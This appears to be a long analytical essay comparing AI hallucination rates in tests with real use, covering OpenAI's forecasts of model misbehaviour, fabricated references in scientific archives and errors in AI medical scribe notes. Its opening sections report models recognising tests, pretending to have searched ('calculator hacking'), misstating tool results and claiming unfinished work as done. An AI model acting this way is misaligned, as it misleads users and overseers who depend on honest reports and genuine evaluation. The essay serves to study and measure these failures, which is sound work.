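Using real conversations helps because the model has little reason to treat them as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecast too optimistic. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of deception than for factual quizzes. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being assessed in 62% of samples from one set of deception tests, but in no more than 1.5% of samples from two question-and-answer tests.

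### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, several weeks after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team did not make entirely before release but could not have fitted to the actual rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

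OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 would be off by that much. OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly a factor of 10, but one forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

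The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, but a much simpler method does about as well. If OpenAI had run no simulation and assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, the median error would also have been a factor of about 1.5, based on the rates that Williams and colleagues list for the 20 behaviors.

The same problem affects the correlation between forecast and actual rates, which the team reports as 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out to about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. Some behaviors are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets their usual order right will have a high correlation.

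Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally and found no overall advantage for the simulation. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score, which measures how well the forecasts fit the actual counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better where behavior changed substantially. It was more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, which is reasonable. But the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do poorly on behaviors chosen because they changed.

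### Ordinary prompts against difficult ones

OpenAI also compared the simulation with one of its usual safety tests, which uses difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison is relevant to hallucination benchmarks because AA-Omniscience also uses questions selected for difficulty.

The team tested whether each method could predict if a behavior would become more or less common. Where the actual rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases involved harmful content because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for the other behaviors. Across all 27 comparisons for harmful content, including small changes, the simulation was correct 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

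The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. Three of those involved extremist content. The models in these comparisons produced none on the difficult prompts, so that test predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The result still favors ordinary prompts, but the difference is too small to show that difficult prompts are a poor guide in general.

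When the simulation was far off, the main cause was usually its setting rather than the choice of conversations. The team showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the actual rates. With a perfect setting, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

A simulated web search may return different pages from a real one, which could make factual errors much harder to forecast. In OpenAI's production tests, which of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did better depended on whether they browsed the web.

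### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. That is too unreliable for choosing between models, but fairly good for conversations that were at least a year old and began with much weaker models.

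Outsiders also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader reads along with the reply when checking for behaviors such as deception. Without the reasoning, the average forecast error for these behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference this large could easily be due to chance. A grader checking for ordinary factual errors would not need the reasoning, because it can compare the reply with outside sources.

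### What the study measured about false statements

Several of the 20 behaviors involve telling users something false. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 127 | 322 |
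| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Claimed experiences | Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49 | 15 | 35 |

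The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. The forecast for fabricated facts implied that the rate would fall by about half from GPT-5.2's actual rate, but it rose by 20%.

Without the forecast for fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a better average score than GPT-5.2's old rates. An error in the registered data had hidden this problem. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the old rate look like a bad predictor. Williams and colleagues corrected the figure and disclosed that the correction counted against their method.

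Even a perfect forecast of how often a model fabricates facts would reveal little about how often it hallucinates, because the grader counts a reply only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. A wrong birthday given with no sign of doubt in the reasoning is a hallucination, but the grader does not count it. Such errors are probably far more common. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27% of replies, while OpenAI's December test found major factual errors in 5.8% of the model's responses with browsing on. The second rate is about twenty times the first, although the samples and graders differ.

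OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that the grader is less precise in this category, so a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms. False alarms can hide real changes. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags all of them but also wrongly flags another 200. If fabrications double to 200 and false alarms stay constant, the number of flagged replies rises only from 300 to 400, an increase of a third.

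Checking the forecast after release wouldn't expose this weakness, because OpenAI uses the same grader both times. If the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are wrong.

OpenAI has not yet published a second check of this kind for ChatGPT. It made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could not compare them fairly with the actual rates. For the GPT-5.6 card, it instead replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.5 times for deception and similar behaviors. That measures how realistic the simulation is, but doesn't show whether a forecast for a new model would be right.

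OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation of the company's internal coding work but none of ordinary ChatGPT use. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still tests for hallucinations only on conversations that users had flagged.

### A test for ordinary factual errors

OpenAI could run the missing test with tools it already has. Before releasing a model, it would replay a random sample of recent conversations and grade the factual claims in each reply as it did for GPT-5. It would then publish a forecast of the share of replies with a major factual error. After release, it would grade a fresh sample of real replies the same way.

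Measuring factual errors this way would take far fewer conversations than the study of misbehavior. OpenAI estimates that its simulation can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but major factual errors are much more common than that. If 5.8% of replies contain one, a random sample of 10,000 replies would give the rate to within about half a percentage point.

The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that the new model errs as often as the old one. OpenAI should also compare it with a forecast based on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience scores, using the past relationship between those scores and errors in real use. If the benchmark forecast were as accurate, developers could skip the simulation, and outsiders could make their own forecasts from public scores. One release would provide only one overall comparison, so OpenAI would need to cover several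 releases and report separate rates for subjects such as law, health and finance.

Human experts would need to check some of the grading from before and after release. OpenAI should also measure the actual error rate for more than a couple of weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of that variation and could also affect factual errors.

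Outside researchers could try a weaker version without OpenAI's help, as long as the older models remain available. They could give WildChat questions to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with browsing on, grade the answers for major errors, and compare the results with the 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% that OpenAI published in December 2025. If the rates were similar and the models ranked in the same order, researchers would have some reason to use the public questions to test models from companies that publish no production figures.

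## How many fabricated references survive human checking

Scientific references allow the cleanest comparison between hallucination rates in tests and in real use, because a cited work either exists or does not, and anyone can count the references in a paper. Researchers can calculate the share of published references that are fabricated and compare it with the share that models invent in tests.

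In most tests without a search engine, models have invented between 10% and 90% of the references they supplied. In most archives of scientific papers, the estimated rate of fabricated references in 2025 was below 0.5%. The difference depends on how many references authors take from AI and how many of the fabricated ones people remove before publication.

### How often models invent references

In experiments from 2023 to 2025, models fabricated 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they supplied, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to models released up to May 2026. The team took 69 passages from published papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder and asked the models to supply it without web access.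 The team then searched four databases for every title and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them listed the work.

Across all 26 models, 55% of responses were fabricated references, compared with 35% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but only because it declined to answer 52% of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, fabricated 13%.

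These rates may be too high for ordinary requests because, in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one that the team had already identified as fabricated. The Princeton test of court filings had the same problem. But the rates also leave out incorrect author lists, which were common. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, it listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually got the first author right and invented the others.

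How often models fabricate references also depends on what the user asks for. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models listed references in 40 fields of computer science. The share that the team could not match to a real work ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. Averaged over the models, it was 29% for research on language processing and 80% for research on digital libraries. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that ten other models all fabricated more references when asked for recent works than for classic ones.

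### Models that can look references up

Models invent far fewer references when they choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), each model received records of real papers and picked which to cite. No model had an average fabrication rate above 1.2% in the first round.

Access to a search engine protects less reliably against fabricated references. Xu and colleagues ran their test with online search on and off and found no consistent effect, possibly because a model can have a search tool and not use it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, found that models that rarely or never searched invented 2% to 24% of the statute sections they cited, while the leading commercial models invented almost none.

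Among late-2026 models working from memory in the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Statutes are probably easier to cite correctly than papers, because a country has a limited number of laws with numbered sections, while science has many millions of papers with arbitrary titles. Still, the results fit the Stanford finding that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works. The 35% from the biomedical test may already be out of date for the best models.

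Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, cite web addresses as well as papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links supplied by ten systems from 2025. It counted an address as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The rate was 10.7% for two research agents combined and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied most of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than the rate for most of the models with ordinary search.

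Rao and colleagues also gave three models a program for testing their own links. The share of links that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. A bad link can still accompany a real article, since a model can invent the address alone. But the result suggests that the fabrication rate for an author using AI in 2025 could have ranged from about 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the request and whether the software checked its own output.

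### References that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues searched 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for fabricated ones. The papers came from four archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) host preprints, which authors post before a journal has reviewed them. PubMed Central holds biomedical articles that journals have published.

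The team searched for each title in a large index of scholarly works and found 95.1% of them. It then used a language model to remove websites and other nonacademic sources and to correct titles that its software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, it looked for the rest in Google Scholar.

Some real references still match nothing, because the databases are incomplete or a title has errors. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier level as the baseline for ordinary errors and count only the excess above it as hallucinated. If *u* is the unmatched share in a given month and *b* the baseline, the estimated field rate is

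*u* − *b*.

By August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were hallucinated, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team estimates that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued after August.

The method can't show whether any particular reference is fabricated. It also assumes that the baseline would have stayed constant without AI. If ordinary mismatches in PubMed Central had risen by 0.1 percentage points for another reason, such as more citations of works too new for the databases, the estimate would fall from 0.27% to 0.17%. AI probably still caused much of the rise, because arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

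Most fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched to any publication rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be matched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer therefore usually has to find one or two fabricated references in a list of dozens.

### What moderators and journals catch

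Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of fabricated references that survive at two stages. They had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected before they appeared on the site, and they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past the moderators. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They keep out some fabricated references only by rejecting the whole manuscript, often for other faults.

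The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. The figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure everything that peer review stops. It could also be too high if some of the unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, because an editor would have had no reason to remove them.

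Neither figure covers the author's own checking, which happens before anyone else sees the manuscript. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who led the biomedical test, described a failure at that stage in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese news interview. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, because he knew about hallucinations, checked all the references. He still missed a false reference that the chatbot had inserted, and a journal editor questioned it. Because the editor caught it before publication, the reference would not appear in any audit of published papers.

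### The Lancet audit

Topaz then led an audit of PubMed Central. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, covers 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Among papers published in 2023, one in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The team checked references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number of a paper's record in PubMed, the main biomedical index. Software compared the title in each reference with the title in the record and flagged the reference if they differed. Further filters, including a language model, removed references flagged only because of formatting errors or shortened titles. The team then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated only if none had a match.

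The system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries, and the system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were not fabricated. This check doesn't show how many fabricated references the system missed.

Unlike the count of court cases, these rates can't have risen just because people published more papers, and the team screened every year with the same system. But AI may not explain the whole rise. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing may have contributed. It also puts the delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days, so the sharp increase from mid-2024 fits the spread of AI tools during 2023.

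### Two estimates for PubMed Central

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but they report their results in different units. Zhao and colleagues' sample of 374,807 papers had 19,245,787 references, or about 51 per paper. Their rate of 0.27% therefore equals

0.0027 × 51.35 × 10,000 ≈ 1,390

fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit reports 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025.

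| | Zhao and colleagues | Lancet audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
| References per paper | 51 | 51, of which the team checked 39 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 1,390 | 51.3 |
| Fabricated share of the references checked | 0.27% | about 0.013% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 27. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years of papers. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because the rate was rising and the Lancet figure is for later months, so it should be the higher of the two.

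The Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which is probably a major cause. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number, perhaps because a model had made one up.

The audit left out 23% of references, or about 115,000 per 10,000 papers, because they had no identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe them as mostly websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index, but if only 1.2% of them were fabricated, they would account for the entire gap between the two audits. That is higher than Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central as a whole, but fabricated references should be more common among those without an identifier. If this explains the gap, looking up 2,000 randomly chosen references that the audit left out should reveal about 24 fabricated ones.

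The filters may have removed other fabricated references. Strict filters made sense because even a low false alarm rate would have made most flags wrong. If a program wrongly flags 1% of real references, and 0.27% of all references are fabricated, almost four in five of its flags will be wrong even if it catches every fabrication. With strict filters, the program avoids such errors but probably misses some invented titles that resemble real ones.

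Zhao and colleagues could also have overcounted, because their estimate includes anything that raised the unmatched share after 2022. But causes other than fabrication would have to account for over 96% of their excess to bring it down to the Lancet figure. The true rate for late 2025 probably lies between the two estimates, and the evidence doesn't show where.

### Audits of conference papers

Conference papers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The company GPTZero checked papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and The Decoder reported the results in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covers the same conference and three others. Xu and colleagues audited eight AI and security conferences over six years. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) covers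 research on teaching computing, including the field's Technical Symposium.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | At least one confirmed hallucinated reference | 51 (1.1%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two references to nonexistent works or with substantially wrong authors | about 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight conferences, 2020–2025 | At least one reference with an untraceable title or severe errors | 604 (1.1%) |
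| Denny and colleagues | Technical Symposium, 2026 | At least one reference with verifiably invented details | 2.3% |

GPTZero found about 2 hallucinated references per 100 NeurIPS papers, while Russinovich and colleagues' result implies at least 10 per 100, since each affected paper has two or more. These can't both be good estimates of the same thing. Part of the difference is in the definition, because Russinovich and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if it has a real title but mostly invented authors. GPTZero also reported only references it had confirmed were hallucinated.

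At 30 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv works out to about 12 fabricated references per 100 papers. That is close to the higher NeurIPS figure, although arXiv covers many more fields.

Confirming each case by hand avoids false alarms but can undercount. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged ones. They confirmed 739 as fabricated, or 0.034% of all 2.2 million. The rate in 2025 was 81% higher than the average for earlier years, but still no more than 0.06%, far below Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv.

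To see whether the software had missed many invalid references, the team checked 400 that it had passed and found no invalid ones. That sample is too small to rule out many misses. If 0.5% of the passed references were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain none of them about one time in seven.

Automated counts can also be too high. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reports that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that software could not trace. By the paper's breakdown, 78.5% of these phantoms were real works whose details the software had garbled when reading the file. Only 5.1% were pure inventions, which amounts to 48 of all 5,514 references, or 0.9%.

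*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compared five checking programs on 104 hand-verified references. RefChecker, which produced the higher NeurIPS figure, caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Some of those 36 flags may have been warnings about minor details, which Russinovich and colleagues exclude from their count, but a user still can't treat a flag as proof that a reference is fabricated.

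In all these audits, some fabricated references got past expert reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five reviewers had read each affected NeurIPS paper that GPTZero found. Such cases are also increasing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. Denny and colleagues found 3 hallucinated references at the 2025 Technical Symposium and 17 at the next one.

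### Working back to the survival rate

Three factors link the laboratory rate to the field rate. Let *h* be the share of AI-supplied references that are fabricated, *a* the share of all references that authors take from AI, and *s* the survival rate, the share of fabricated references that remain after all human checking. Then, approximately,

field rate = *a* × *h* × *s*.

Suppose that *h* is 20%, near the bottom of the range from earlier experiments. The field rate on arXiv was 0.39%, so

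*a* × *s* = 0.0039 ÷ 0.20 = 0.0195,

or about 2%. Many pairs of values give this result.

| Share of references taken from AI | Survival rate | Fabricated references that people removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 5% | 39% | 61% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 4% | 96% |

In the top row, authors rarely take references from AI and almost never check them, while in the bottom row they take half their references from AI and catch nearly every false one. The reference lists on arXiv would look the same in both cases. A larger audit would measure the 0.39% more precisely but would still give only the product of the two factors.

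If, as estimated, 78.8% of fabricated references got past the moderators, the rate in submitted manuscripts was at most about 0.5% (0.39 ÷ 0.788). The share of references taken from AI, multiplied by the share of fabricated ones that survived the authors' own checks, was then at most 2.5% (0.5 ÷ 20). Most of the gap between 20% and 0.39% must therefore come from authors not asking AI for references or removing the fabricated ones before submitting.

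The 2% figure also depends on the laboratory rate and the audit. The next table gives *a* × *s* for three laboratory rates. The 5% rate is roughly what Rao and colleagues found for links from models with search, and the 35% rate is the biomedical test's figure for 2026 models.

| Archive and field rate | If *h* is 5% | If *h* is 20% | If *h* is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, 0.39% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
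| bioRxiv, 0.21% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| SSRN, 1.91% | 38% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues, 0.27% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| PubMed Central, Lancet audit, 0.013% | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

For PubMed Central alone, the answers range from 0.04% to 5.4%. The table also gives a lower limit on *h*, because neither *a* nor *s* can exceed 100%. If Zhao and colleagues' estimate is right, the tools that SSRN authors used must have fabricated at least 1.91% of the references they supplied. The models that chose from supplied records had rates of at most 1.2%, so they could not have produced that many even if authors had taken every reference from them and checked nothing.

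The formula leaves out copying. An author can take a fabricated reference from someone else's paper without using AI. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers, and Zhao and colleagues found growing numbers of nonexistent works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them. If half of the fabricated references on arXiv were copies, the product for references taken directly from AI would fall from 2% to 1%.

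In the Lancet audit, fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than 12-fold between 2023 and the end of 2025. If models invented a smaller share of references by the end of that period, *a* × *s* in the formula must have grown even more than the fabrication rate did, unless paper mills or copying explain the rise. As with invented court citations, the failures became more common while the models were probably improving. But the audit can't show whether authors relied on AI more or checked it less.

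### Data that would separate use from checking

Existing figures on AI use don't measure *a*. An analysis that Topaz and colleagues cite in their biomedical test estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, but an author who asks a chatbot only to correct grammar may get no references from it. In Naser's test, the ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't request them. However, the chatbot Topaz used to polish his text did add a reference.

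Surveys give some idea of the survival rate, *s*. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 86.7% of AI users said they always verify references from AI. If they caught every fabrication and the other users caught none, *s* would be 13%, and arXiv authors would be taking about 15% of their references from AI. If they instead missed a third, *s* would be 42% and the share taken from AI about 5%. Both estimates assume that the two groups take equally many references from AI per person.

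Self-reports are a weak basis for choosing between them. The same survey had only 94 valid responses, and 41.5% of respondents said they copy reference entries in a standard file format without checking them. Of the 30 reviewers who answered, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly.

Researchers could measure checking directly by giving scientists a draft in their own field with a known number of fabricated references, asking them to prepare it for submission, and counting how many of the fabrications remained. The participants would probably check more carefully than usual because they knew they were being studied, so the result would be a lower limit on the survival rate. The experiment also would not measure how often authors take references from AI.

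Journals and conferences could measure the later stages from their own records. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles back to their authors if the references raise concerns, according to *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations of nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. If journals and conferences published how many fabricated references they found at submission, after review and in the final version, readers could calculate how many each check removed.

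AI companies have the missing data on use. A company could take a random sample of conversations in which people asked for references, identify the fabricated titles, and search for them in papers published over the following year. Many of these users would be students or people who never publish, so the share of fabricated titles that appeared in print would be lower than the survival rate among authors. Companies would also need permission to use the conversations this way.

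Authors' drafts would provide all three factors. A conference could choose 500 accepted papers at random and ask the authors for their saved drafts and chatbot conversations. Researchers would count how many references came from AI, how many of those were fabricated, and how many of the fabricated ones remained at submission. At 30 references per paper, with 10% from AI and 20% of those fabricated, the sample would contain about 300 fabricated references. That would be enough to estimate a survival rate of 20% to within about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the fabrications were concentrated in a few papers. Careless authors might be the least willing to hand over their drafts, so the conference would have to announce the requirement before submission, even though some people would then check more carefully.

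## What medical reports and newspaper corrections record

Medicine ought to be a good place to measure how many AI errors remain after human checking. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A hospital can keep both the draft and the version the doctor signs, so researchers with a recording of the visit could count the errors in the draft and see how many remain in the signed note.

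Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often clinicians catch errors in AI-written notes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, wrote in October that the published evidence doesn't show whether they do. Researchers have instead counted errors in drafts, tracked doctors' edits or collected their complaints. Newspaper corrections offer even less evidence because, like court cases, they record failures without the total number of times AI was used.

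### From Whisper to AI scribes

In 2024 a team led by Allison Koenecke of Cornell University tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on about 13,000 short recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, which were whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The team judged 38% of these hallucinations harmful, for example because they described violence. Hallucinations were more common when speakers paused for a long time, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. The findings were relevant to hospitals because companies had already built medical transcription tools on Whisper.

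Research has since moved largely from transcripts to finished notes. An AI scribe typically transcribes the visit, then uses a language model to write the note. This second step can add errors even when the transcript is right. Scribes also still fill gaps with invented details. In one consultation from a 2026 audit, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

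### How often AI-written notes contain errors

That example comes from *One note in three* (2026), for which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, some came from an American research dataset, and the team wrote 40 itself. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to reject each finding, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 31.3% of the notes.

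Some of the 618 findings are the same error found more than once. The team counted about 265 distinct errors under its main grouping, or roughly one for every two notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of the 21 findings in one blind sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another.

Some of the errors could do serious harm. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

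The scribes had no patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied some of the missing names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The standard of review made a much larger difference. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%, but the share rose to 96.5% when Fox and colleagues told one of the same models to count anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

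*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for notes in actual use. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts, omissions in 18%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. About one in 19 had an error that a physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

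| Audit | Notes | Reviewer | Notes with at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict standard | 565 from test consultations | AI models that rejected doubtful findings | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient standard | 115 of the same notes | An AI model that kept anything worth correcting | 96.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 from real visits | The physicians who had seen the patients | 32% |

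The figures in the first and last rows nearly match, but this is weak evidence that the laboratory audit predicted the field rate, because a different instruction to the reviewer would have tripled the laboratory figure. The two studies also agree fairly well on omissions, which Fox and colleagues found in 15.4% of notes.

Other laboratory figures are harder to reconcile with the Davis ratings. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and considered 44% of those hallucinations significant, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, and about 12% would contain a significant one. The 12% is close to the 11.5% at Davis, perhaps because the physicians there overlooked trivial hallucinations.

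A 2025 test of five scribes by Taylor Anderson and colleagues found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. The Davis physicians reported far fewer, about 0.17 per note, counting errors they rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale of harm. Anderson's team used simulated visits, and its reviewers may have been stricter. The Davis physicians worked partly from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and could record each kind of error only once per note.

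Notes that people write also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe company's comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. The company benefits from reporting a high rate for physicians, but a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe needs such a comparison.

### What doctors change before they sign

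Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing data for 960 notes from the scribe's vendor. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. If the unedited notes contained hallucinations as often as the rated ones, at least 1.7% of all notes (11.5% of 14.9%) went into patients' records with a hallucination. The figure could be lower, because physicians presumably leave the best drafts alone. It could be much higher, because physicians who edit a note may still miss a hallucination in it.

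Edits are a poor measure of corrections. The physicians found no problem in 68% of the notes they rated, yet they edited 85% of the notes in the vendor's data, so they must have changed many drafts for other reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edits classified, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved medication. Some edits corrected mistakes, and others added detail that a specialist wanted. The researchers had no recordings and chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so they could not count the errors that remained.

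Surveys have a similar gap because they cover only the errors that respondents noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

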